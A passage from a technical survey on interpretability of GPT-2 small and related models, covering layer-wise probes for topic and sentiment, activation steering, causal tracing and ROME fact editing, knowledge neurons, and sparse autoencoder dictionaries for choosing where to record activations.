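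A correlation of 0.9485 would leave only about 10% of the variance unexplained if the predictions had the right scale and average. The extra four percentage points suggest that the predictions are sometimes too high or too low overall, and Gibson reports a small systematic bias in some neurons, whose cause is unknown. The two medians may come from different neurons, so this comparison is rough.

In tests on individual texts, the method worked well for a neuron that responds to astronomy, because both the astronomy text and the control text had typical densities of stop words. For a neuron that responds to religious writing, it consistently underestimated the contribution on text from the Bible, where the density is abnormal. Gibson suggests choosing a calibration text from the domain being studied, such as program code for a study of code.

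All these checks measure only what six heads contribute to a neuron's input. They leave out the other six heads, the current token and the neuron's bias, and they use "the" as the current token at every position. A neuron could receive a strong signal about dialect from the six heads and stay inactive because something else outweighs it. Gibson also did not remove the dialect neuron to see whether GPT-2 small became worse at predicting British spellings.

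### Word order and the choice of hook

The six-head summary works well for register because it largely ignores word order, and a word like "whilst" is a clue to Commonwealth English wherever it appears. But "The film was good, not bad" and "The film was bad, not good" contain the same words, so an almost evenly weighted sum gives them almost the same value. To tell them apart, GPT-2 has to connect "not" with the word it negates. Other heads in the first layer attend more locally and could start making that connection, and the "hesitate" neuron shows one result of it in layer 3.

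A sum of word scores could still give a rough estimate of a passage's polarity, since favourable reviews usually contain more positive words. A first-layer neuron might compute such a sum, although Gibson's list has none labelled for positive or negative sentiment. The neuron would fail on reviews whose overall polarity differs from that of their individual words.

The expansion layer of block 0 is a reasonable place to start looking for dialect or register in GPT-2 small, preferably at tokens well into the passage. The same information must be in that block's `hook_resid_mid`, but it can't yet be in its `hook_resid_pre`.

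The movie circuit suggests that whether a passage is positive or negative can be read from the residual stream after block 7 at a noun that sums up the passage, or after blocks 8–11 at the last token. The residual stream is also worth recording at commas and periods, though the direct evidence for those positions comes from Pythia and GPT-1.

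## Topic: layer-by-layer probes and steering

Topic is a property of a whole passage rather than a single word. "Match" can appear in a football report or an article about dating, and the rest of the text usually makes clear which it is. But texts on different topics also use different words, so counting words is often enough to identify the topic, without any grammar or context. A probe may therefore find topic in a layer only because the layer still contains information about individual words.

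Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, used a definition of topic that makes this explicit. It comes from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model in which a topic is a set of word probabilities and a document is a mixture of topics, such as 70% sport and 30% business. LDA generates each word by drawing a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic, so word order plays no role. If θ is the mixture, the ideal prediction of the next word is

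p(next word | words so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) · p(θ | words so far) dθ.

The best predictor weighs every possible mixture of topics by how well it fits the words so far. Real text isn't generated this way, but the formula may explain why a model trained only to predict the next word would learn to estimate topic. Zhang and colleagues found that linear probes could recover mixtures like LDA's from GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT. They used the final layer by default, so their results don't show where in the network topic first becomes readable.

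### How averaging exposes word counts

Most topic probes average the vectors of all the tokens in a text. At the embedding, a linear probe with weights u then gives the text the score

u · average = Σ f(w) · s(w), where s(w) = u · E(w).

Here E(w) is the embedding of word w, and f(w) is the share of the text's words that are w. The probe gives each word a fixed score and averages these scores over the text. GPT-2 also adds position embeddings, but for texts of equal length these only add the same constant to each text's average.

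Suppose a probe separates sport from business by scoring "team", "coach" and "match" as 1, "shares", "market" and "profit" as −1, and all other words as 0.

| Text | Sum of scores | Words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coach praised the team after the match | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Match the after coach team the praised the | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Profit rose as the market recovered | −2 | 6 | −0.33 |
| Shares in the team fell | 0 | 5 | 0 |

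The probe classifies the first and third texts correctly, and shuffling the first makes no difference. It gives a tie on the last one, which a reader would recognise as financial news. Longer texts usually contain enough words that indicate the topic to avoid such ties.

In the same model, probe accuracy can rise steeply with depth at a single token but stay nearly flat for the average over tokens. The embedding of a full stop is the same in every text, so a probe on the final full stop starts at chance and improves only as attention brings in information from other words.

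In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a probe using only word counts identified topics more accurately than a probe on a transformer. They generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each from five artificial topics, with no information in the word order. A probe on a small GPT-style transformer trained on these documents identified the main topic 82.8% of the time. A table of word vectors, trained together with its probe, reached 85.8%. When the topics were more evenly mixed, the gap widened, with 70.5% for the transformer and 79.4% for the word vectors. The word vectors had an advantage because they were trained on the topic labels, so GPT-2's own embeddings might not do as well.

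### Topic and style in small story models

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) tested topic more directly in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*. They had GPT-4o-mini write about two million short stories, each from a prompt that specified a topic (such as pirates or school life), a theme, a style and a narrative feature. They then trained GPT-style models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters on the stories and probed the residual stream after each layer for these four labels.

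Topic accuracy was highest at layer 6 of the ten-layer model with 30 million parameters. It was about 30% lower near the first layers of the two largest models. This is some of the best evidence for "topic in the middle", but accuracy for style, whose labels include "humorous" and "melancholic", peaked at the same layer, so the result doesn't support a separate, earlier place for tone.

A weighted sum in which the probe learned which tokens to emphasise worked better than plain averaging, probably because many tokens carry little information about the story. Averaging in uninformative tokens therefore does not fully explain the low scores in early layers.

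Two controls suggest that individual words still account for much of the signal. When the team ablated the trained attention in the largest model, probes kept 50% to 80% of their relative accuracy. When they replaced all of its weights with random ones, probes kept about 40%. A random network hasn't learned anything about pirates, but it still gives different words different vectors, which a probe can learn to use.

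### Task category in three sizes of GPT-2

The closest evidence for GPT-2 comes from Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*. They gave DistilGPT2, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium synthetic prompts for sentiment analysis, addition and factual questions. For each layer, they averaged the token vectors and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict which task each prompt belonged to.

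In GPT-2 small, accuracy rose steadily with depth. In GPT-2 medium, it climbed sharply after the midpoint and levelled off near 90% in the final layers. Raja and Vats report that DistilGPT2 peaked in its middle layers, but their appendix puts the peak around layers 5–6, at the end of the six-block network. None of the three models clearly shows a middle-layer peak.

Task category is also only a stand-in for topic. Addition prompts contain numbers and sentiment prompts contain opinions, so the three tasks differ in format as well as subject. An addition prompt about apples and one about planets would get the same label despite their different topics.

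The accuracies are puzzling. A separate test on the final layer gave 67% for DistilGPT2, 60% for GPT-2 small and 73% for GPT-2 medium. The GPT-2 medium figure is well below the nearly 90% in the layer-by-layer test, although both tests averaged ten random splits of the data. Even 73% seems low for telling sums from film reviews, since checking for digits should separate them almost perfectly. The probes may have had too few training examples, in which case the shape of the curves may not be reliable either.

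### Sentiment and topic in MDLM

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) reports a larger layer-by-layer comparison that covers both halves of the rule, but in MDLM, a diffusion language model, rather than a GPT model. MDLM starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. It has GPT-2 small's architecture, but each token can also draw on later tokens.

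Zhou and colleagues masked half the tokens in each text, averaged the vectors in each layer and trained logistic regression probes. The sentiment probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the topic probes classified news into four categories. The table shows the sentiment results for MDLM and for SEDD, a diffusion model with the same architecture but a different training objective.

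| Layer | MDLM, sentiment | SEDD, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.9% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 82.2% | 77.8% |
| 6 | 83.1% | 79.9% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 82.1% |
| 11 | 84.4% | 83.2% |

In MDLM, accuracy rose by only 3.8 percentage points from layer 0 to its peak at layer 8. The peak is 0.3 points above layer 11, a difference that sampling error could easily produce. SEDD's accuracy fell before it rose, and its best layer was only 1.7 points better than layer 0. Averaging probably explains much of this flatness, since film reviews contain many words that reveal the verdict.

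Topic accuracy in MDLM peaked at 79.1% at layer 11, the last layer. This can't be compared directly with sentiment accuracy, because guessing gives 25% with four equally common categories and 50% with two. Zhou and colleagues describe the topic curve as similar in shape to the sentiment curve, which suggests that it also rose only modestly.

All these scores may be somewhat too high. Each text appeared three times with different tokens masked, and the team used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the examples and tests it on the rest. If they assigned the copies to folds at random, about 96% of test examples had another copy of the same text in the training data, so a probe could score well partly by recognising the text.

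Topic also peaked later than sentiment in two diffusion models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the model with 28 layers, sentiment was most readable at layer 17 and topic at layer 23. In the model with 32 layers, sentiment was most readable at layer 23 and topic at layer 28. The order matches the rule of thumb, but the locations don't, because sentiment peaked well past the early layers and topic peaked in the last third.

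*Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different use of activations, sorting online discussion posts into topics. It used vectors from ERNIE-4.5-0.3B, a small Baidu language model, as input to the sorting system. The resulting groups matched the true categories slightly better with vectors from the final layer (purity 0.520) than with those from layer 6 (0.501), which the paper calls the middle.

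The middle layers are at best a rough guide to where to read topic. The story models support reading there, as do the neurons for particular sources of text that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia's middle layers. But the averaged probes on GPT-2 and MDLM do best near the end, and the MDLM results suggest that reading much earlier loses little. If a layer of GPT-2 small works well for topic, it is worth running the same probe on the averaged embeddings to see how much the layer adds to the words themselves.

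### Adding a wedding direction to GPT-2 XL

Steering tests whether changing the activations changes what the model writes about, which probing can't do. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, with a method they call activation addition.

To steer the model towards weddings, they ran it once on the word "weddings" and once on a blank space, and recorded the residual stream entering block l each time. They subtracted the second recording from the first, multiplied the difference by a coefficient c and added it to the stream at the same depth while the model processed a new prompt:

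h_new = h_prompt + c · (h_weddings − h_blank).

If the stream were a single number, with values of 36 for "weddings", 30 for the blank and 20 for a word in the new prompt, then c = 1 would add the difference of 6 and change the 20 to 26. The subtraction removes what the two recordings share, such as the effect of being the second token. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" at layer 6 made GPT-2 XL's continuation of "I hate you because" kinder, but adding "Love" alone at layer 10 didn't.

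The team tried every layer with c = 1 and the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". The vector already worked at the first layer. Its effect peaked at layer 6 and then declined. At the peak, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Turner's *gpt2 steering paper announcement* shows an average of nearly 1.8 wedding words per completion at the peak and almost no effect after layer 35.

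Layer 6 of 48 is at the same relative depth as layer 1.5 in GPT-2 small, so the best place to steer topic in this test was early. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work to say that intervening in the middle layers is most effective, but their own sweep contradicts this, at least for the topic of weddings.

The early peak doesn't show that GPT-2 XL represents topic mainly in layer 6, though. The vector changed the stream at only one position, the word "I" at the start of the prompt, because "weddings" is a single token and both recordings start with the same end-of-text token, where their difference is zero. To affect the continuation, the change had to reach later tokens through attention. A change at a deeper layer has fewer blocks left to act through, as with Eisape and colleagues' edits to the parse, so some decline with depth was inevitable.

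Turner and colleagues found that the length of another vector, "Anger" minus "Calm", fell with depth relative to the residual stream. If the wedding vector behaves similarly, a fixed coefficient may also have steered later layers more weakly. Counting wedding words also gives a high score to a completion that just repeats them. The team tested for side effects at layer 16, where the vector improved predictions of wedding-related sentences and barely affected predictions of other sentences.

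Layer 6 was not specific to topic, since the team found that "Love" minus "Hate" also worked best there. A vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. The team chose these layers through informal searches, but the results don't suggest that tone has to be steered earlier than topic.

Steering also seems to need more than word identity. When the team added the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, the completions were hardly any angrier. A difference recorded just before layer 2 had a larger effect, and one recorded at layer 20 had the largest. The embedding vectors are also much shorter than those at layer 20, which may explain part of the contrast.

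### The best layer for reading and the best for steering

Zhou and colleagues both probed and steered MDLM, which allows a more direct comparison. They used sparse autoencoder features to push its output towards positive or negative sentiment, and measured how much the share of positive texts changed between the two extremes.

| Layers steered in MDLM | Change in share of positive texts |
|---|---|
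| 5–7 | 74.2 points |
| 7–9 | 70.3 points |
| 8–10 | 62.1 points |
| 9–11 | 59.8 points |

Sentiment was easiest to read in layers 8–11 but easiest to steer from layers 5–7, the earliest group tested. Topic was most readable at layer 11, but steering layers 5–7 changed the share of sports texts by 100 percentage points, the largest change possible.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of blocks left to amplify a change. That can't be the whole explanation, because SEDD has the same number of blocks and showed the opposite pattern. Steering its layers 8–10 moved sentiment by 90.8 points, compared with 38.8 for layers 5–7. The best layer for steering therefore depends on how a model was trained, and probes can't reliably find it.

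Even within one layer, the best direction for reading may be a poor one for steering. Suppose positive and negative texts differ by 1 on average in each of two coordinates, but the variance within each group is 1 in the first coordinate and 100 in the second. The best linear probe gives noisy coordinates less weight by dividing each difference by the coordinate's variance, so its weights are 1 and 0.01. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore change almost only the first coordinate, although positive and negative texts differ in both.

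In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested that question in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions between the best probe and the difference in averages, adjusting the steering strength so that each direction had the same side effect on unrelated text. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference in averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The result may not carry over to topic or to GPT-2 small, because they tested only truthfulness and sentiment, and in much larger models. Turner and colleagues' subtraction is the simplest version of a difference in averages, with one example on each side.

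## Middle-layer MLPs and factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Middle-layer MLPs became a popular place to record activations largely because of research on how models recall facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. A fact like this is different from a text's topic, because an article about the Space Needle could be about architecture, tourism or earthquakes, and the city would be the same in each. The experiments below compare MLPs with the residual stream at different depths, but they don't directly test whether middle layers carry topic.

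### Keys that match patterns and values that predict words

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an MLP works like a memory with one entry per neuron. Each neuron's input direction is a key that matches a pattern in the text, and its output direction is a value that the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match.

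Keys and values are new names for parts of the same computation, so the substance of the proposal is its claim about what they represent. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 10 random neurons in each layer, collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them.

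The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about TV shows. The patterns were mostly about wording in layers 1–9 and mostly about meaning in layers 10–16, so subject matter was clearest in this model's upper layers rather than its middle ones. Looking only at the strongest examples can make a neuron seem more specific than it is, as with the German word fragment in Pythia-70M.

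The evidence about values is weaker. The team converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and compared the top token with the one that followed the example that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1–10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons. The neurons also work in combination. In at least 68% of examples, the top token for a layer's whole output was not the top token for any single neuron in that layer.

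### Tracing the Space Needle to Seattle

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that GPT-2 XL needs to recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
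2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and layer. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures that activation's effect.

For a similar prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the clean run and 0.001 with noise.

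Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The table shows how much of the lost probability returned when different activations were restored. Layers are numbered from 0 to 47.

| Restored activations | Token | Layers | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
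| Residual stream | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs | Last token of the subject | 13–22 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the subject | Best group of ten | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | 28–37 | 8.0 points |
| Residual stream | Last token of the prompt | 47 | All of the loss, by construction |

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. In our example, the MLPs would add "is in Seattle" to the vector at "le", the last piece of "Needle", before the model processes "downtown".

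These layers are somewhat earlier than "middle" implies. The residual-stream peak, layer 15, is the last layer in the first third of GPT-2 XL. The equivalent depth in GPT-2 small is around layer 4. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 medium and large, but the peak layers varied, so layer 4 is only a rough estimate.

### Ten MLPs against one residual vector

The MLP and attention figures come from restoring ten layers at once, while the residual-stream figures come from restoring one vector. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, which Meng and colleagues took to mean that the decisive information builds up over several layers.

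Suppose, for example, that each of ten MLPs adds 1 to a "Seattle" direction, and a later attention head copies the city only if the total is at least 8. With noise, every MLP adds 0. Restoring one MLP raises the total to only 1, so the head still doesn't copy the city. Restoring the residual stream after the tenth MLP raises the total to 10, so it does. The fact is easy to detect in the stream, although no single MLP adds enough to make the head copy it.

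The ten-layer groups also locate the effect only roughly, because each covers a fifth of GPT-2 XL. When Hase and colleagues used smaller groups, many facts' peaks moved towards the first or last layers. The size of the residual-stream effect is uncertain too. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues report a restored probability of 15.0% at layer 15. That would be a gain of 6.5 points, about the same as for the ten MLPs, instead of 8.7.

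A test that blocks the MLPs gives better evidence that they matter. The researchers restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer now had little effect, while restoring a later one worked almost as well as before. Blocking attention produced no such change. Information about the subject therefore has to pass through the MLPs before it can help with the answer, and most of this processing is complete by the higher layers.

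The last subject token isn't always the important one. In "Windows Media Player", the token that mattered for recalling Microsoft was "Windows". In "Mitsubishi Electric", the token that mattered for recalling the location of the headquarters was in "Mitsubishi". A hook placed automatically at the end of each name would miss these tokens.

### Editing a fact in one MLP

Meng and colleagues then tested whether they could change a fact by editing one MLP, using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treated the whole post-GELU vector as the key, whereas Geva and colleagues treated each neuron separately. The projection matrix `W_out` turns this key into a value.

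To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME records the key k* at the last subject token, averaged over several contexts. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes `W_out` so that k* produces v*. For any other key k, the edit changes the MLP output by

s(k) · (v* − old value of k*), where s(k) = (k · C⁻¹k*) / (k* · C⁻¹k*).

The matrix C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. The factor s(k) is 1 for the Space Needle's key, k*, so that key's value becomes exactly v*. For a key unrelated to k* by this measure, s(k) is 0 and the value stays the same.

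Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases on the original wording and 96.4% on paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it was the more probable one in 75.4% of cases after editing and 78.1% before. Edits generalised best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. Meng and colleagues saw this as confirmation that tracing had found where the facts are stored.

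### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Hase and colleagues checked this by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one with ROME at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

Larger tracing effects did not go with more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

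The 94.7% mostly reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others, because ROME achieved an average score above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little for success on paraphrases, where the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, including erasing and strengthening facts, and repeated part of the analysis on GPT-2 XL. Tracing never added more than about three percentage points to the variation explained.

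The two studies are compatible because Meng and colleagues compared averages. Layers near 18 can be the best place to edit on average even if tracing the Space Needle fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing it. Meng and colleagues had already suggested that any middle MLP could store any fact. Hase and colleagues found that edits also worked outside the middle, at layers 1 and 25 of the 28 in GPT-J.

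A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the original fact was stored at the edited layer, because the edit may override it. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-2 XL in *KnowledgeDebugger*. When they converted the residual stream into next-token predictions at each layer, the correct "South" (for South Africa) became the top continuation of "Elon Musk was born in" at about layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top continuation at layer 24, so the model didn't process the new fact in the same way as the old one.

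Tracing the same fact can also give different layers when the prompt is worded differently. Benz and colleagues traced the Space Needle's location to layer 18 with "is located in downtown" and layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. These examples are hand-picked, but they are a good reason not to choose a hook from a single trace.

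Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation based on two 8-billion-parameter models. They passed the subject's vector through only a few chosen layers and filled in the skipped layers with activations from a different subject. Recall usually needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts had at least one alternative set of layers that worked. An edit might therefore succeed by changing any necessary step, regardless of where the fact is stored.

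The evidence still supports a weaker form of the localisation claim, that MLPs over a broad range of layers help to recall facts, usually at the end of the subject's name. It doesn't support assigning a particular fact to a particular layer. Researchers still use average traces to choose a range of layers. For example, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the method on Gemma-2-2B and used it to select layers 3–10 for editing.

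### Names as multi-token embeddings

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how the MLPs in Pythia-2.8B process an athlete's name when the model recalls whether the athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used athletes with two-token names, such as "Michael Jordan".

They reduced the recall process to a small part of the model. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the first name to the surname's token, where the two names are roughly added together. The MLPs in layers 2–6 then process this sum, and a linear readout identifies the sport. This reduced model identified the correct sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

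A linear readout of the summed names could not do this reliably. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so both names should get a high basketball score. But their scores would have the same sum as those of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", so at least one of these recombined names would score as high as the average of the two real players. The MLPs have to respond to the combination of first and last name, much as they do for "social security".

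Nanda and colleagues call the result a multi-token embedding because it represents a whole name, as an ordinary embedding represents a single token. Linear probes can then read attributes such as the person's sport from the residual stream at the surname.

The team largely failed to explain how individual neurons do this. The clearest exception was neuron 6045 in layer 5. Given one baseball player and one other athlete at random, it was more active on the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, it also responded to "External" in "External links", and its input and output directions were similar (cosine 0.456), so it partly strengthened information that was already there.

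Probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly across layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Blocking the connections between the MLPs damaged recall, so the MLPs depend on one another's outputs rather than each looking up the sport independently. Nanda and colleagues recommend treating these layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors they produce.

These MLPs are in the first quarter of a 32-layer model, earlier than the peak in GPT-2 XL. The experiment covers only one type of fact and only two-token names, so the difference may come from the facts tested as well as from the models. Recall may also involve more than the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that several independent mechanisms contribute additively to the correct answer.

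### Supposed knowledge neurons in GPT-2 small

A stronger version of the storage idea assigns facts to individual neurons. In 2022, Dai and colleagues reported "knowledge neurons" in BERT, which they found with a method called integrated gradients. The method gradually raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value a and adds up the effect on the probability P of the correct answer:

score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα.

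In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to the last MLP in GPT-2 small, in layer 11, and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. If the top-scoring neurons stored facts, prompts about Paris and Jupiter should have had different ones.

Balogh had already identified 27 neurons in this MLP as a routing system. Seven of them are active on most ordinary text, and when at least five of these are active, the MLP slightly lowers the probability of the correct next token on average. The other 20 are most active when the next token is hard to predict. Some push the prediction towards common words such as "the", while others suppress wrong candidates. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 supposed knowledge neurons were among the 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Chance is a low baseline, though,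 because the method selects influential neurons and many of the 27 are active on most tokens.

Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 points on average, and raised it for 17 of the 20 prompts. The opposite should happen if the neurons store the answer. If the method varies one neuron at a time, its score is exactly P(a) − P(0), so zeroing any one neuron with a positive score must lower the probability. The rise could come from interactions among the 20 neurons, or from a ranking that ignored the sign of the scores. Balogh doesn't specify whether the ranking took the sign into account.

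"Routing" may also be too strong a word, because zeroing the neuron that best signals difficult tokens changed the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1%. It is safer to conclude that these neurons respond to how predictable the text is, and that a high score doesn't show that a neuron stores a fact.

Meng and colleagues' editing tests in GPT-2 XL support that conclusion. The new answer was more probable than the old one in only 28.7% of cases after an edit to knowledge neurons, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

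Balogh argues that the results also change how we should understand ROME, but ROME edits a middle MLP at the subject's last token, whereas Balogh studied the last MLP at the point where the model predicts the answer. By then, attention has already brought in much of the information, as Meng and colleagues' traces also suggest. Balogh found no comparable routing system in layers 0–10 and accepts that middle MLPs may promote correct answers.

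### Recording a middle MLP or the residual stream

Recording `hook_mlp_out` in each block shows which MLPs write something related to Seattle, whereas a residual-stream hook can't show which module supplied a fact. Replacing those MLP outputs tests whether the answer depends on them. The test that blocked the MLPs also needs an MLP-output hook, because it changes the stream while holding the MLP outputs fixed. For ROME, the relevant site is `hook_post`, which holds the key.

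A residual-stream hook can detect a fact that ten MLPs build up together, even when each contribution is too small to matter alone. The stream at a name's last token is therefore the better first place to check whether GPT-2 small has recalled something about that name. MLP hooks become useful once you know from the stream where the information appears, and they should cover several neighbouring blocks.

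## Single neurons and learned features as ways to read each site

The best unit for interpreting a recording depends on the site. Researchers can read the MLP's hidden layer neuron by neuron, because it has a privileged basis, or through learned features, which are directions found from data. The residual stream and the MLP output have no neurons of their own, so researchers have to use learned features there.

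Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to features learned by sparse autoencoders. Several studies from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Almost all of their evidence comes from models far larger than GPT-2 small, but the best-known dictionaries of learned features were trained on GPT-2 small.

### Residual-stream dictionaries for GPT-2 small

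Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) presents 12 SAEs, one for each layer. For a stream vector x, each SAE computes a list of feature activations f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b.

The list f has 24,576 entries, one per feature, and most of them are zero for any given token. Training minimises

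‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f).

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty for using features. The table shows six of the 12 layers. The last column gives GPT-2's average prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the real stream. Without the replacement, the error is 3.3.

| Layer | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in use | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
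| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 98.1% | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 94.9% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

Bloom's summary gives the number of active features in the first layer as 5, but the detailed results give 12.2. Either way, the number rises several-fold by layer 9 and then drops.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing learned features, lists the layer 2 dictionary under `blocks.2.hook_resid_pre`, which is the residual stream before block 2 runs. If all 12 dictionaries follow this convention, the layer 0 dictionary reads only the embeddings.

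Layer 0 is a useful check on what the counts of active features mean, because the stream there holds only two facts, the token and its position in the text. The SAE still uses about 12 features to describe them. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, twice the number of features in the dictionary, so the SAE can't give every token its own feature and has to describe many of them with combinations of features. The number of active features is therefore not a count of the concepts in the stream.

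### Why the feature count rises with depth

Part of the rise comes from the way Bloom trained the SAEs, using the same penalty λ at every layer even though the vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that the middle layers represent more things at once than the early layers.

Suppose a vector contains a single feature of strength s. The SAE chooses the activation f that minimises (s − f)² + λf, which is f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature registers only if its strength is above 1. If every strength is three times as large in a later layer, a feature of strength 0.5 becomes 1.5 and registers, although its share of the vector is the same. A fixed penalty therefore encourages sparsity less strongly in later layers. Bloom credits this explanation to Georg Lang.

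That can't be the full explanation, because a weaker penalty should make reconstruction easier, but the variance explained fell at every step from layer 0 to layer 10. The feature count also dropped after layer 9, while the sum of the activations kept growing. The content of the residual stream evidently changes too. Measuring how much would require retraining the dictionaries with the penalty scaled to the length of the vectors, or with the same number of active features at every layer.

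The number of unused features is just as hard to interpret. About a fifth of the dictionary went unused in layers 0 to 2, compared with almost none from layer 5 on. This may be because early layers have less to represent, but a relatively stronger penalty also leaves more features unused, and Bloom later found an error in the code meant to revive them.

Bloom's example features seem to follow the familiar progression from words to subjects. One at layer 2 responds to "President" and promotes the first names of presidents, and another responds to the letter "c" where the tokeniser has cut it off the front of a word. A further layer 2 feature on Neuronpedia promotes "cleaner", "cleaning" and other relatives of "clean". A layer 5 feature is active on short stretches of thanks or apology, and a layer 10 feature responds to violence and conflict. If anything, these examples place tone in the middle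 layers and topic in the late ones. However, Bloom offers the examples as anecdotes and warns that the usual displays of a feature's strongest activations can be very misleading.

### Dictionaries and transcoders for the MLP

A feature in a residual-stream dictionary may come from any earlier block. To see what one block's MLP adds, researchers need a dictionary for that MLP.

OpenAI has released such dictionaries for GPT-2 small, trained on MLP outputs and, in an earlier set, on the post-GELU activations. The one Neuronpedia lists for block 0's MLP output has 131,072 features, or about 43 for every neuron in that MLP. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, a rule known as top-k. This avoids the problem with Bloom's penalty, but layers at different depths then have to be compared by reconstruction error instead of by the number of active features.

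The post-GELU activations contain information that the MLP output lacks. `W_out` maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so many different activation patterns produce the same output. For example, if two neurons have exactly opposite output directions and both have an activation of 3, their contributions cancel, and the MLP writes the same thing as if both were at zero. A dictionary trained on the post-GELU activations may use a feature to represent this difference. Because the difference is absent from the MLP output, it can't affect later blocks, and a dictionary trained on the output can't represent it. The post-GELU site is therefore better for studying what the MLP computes, and the output is better for studying what it passes on.

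Transcoders cover both ends. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict its output through a wide layer in which only a few features are active:

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activations).

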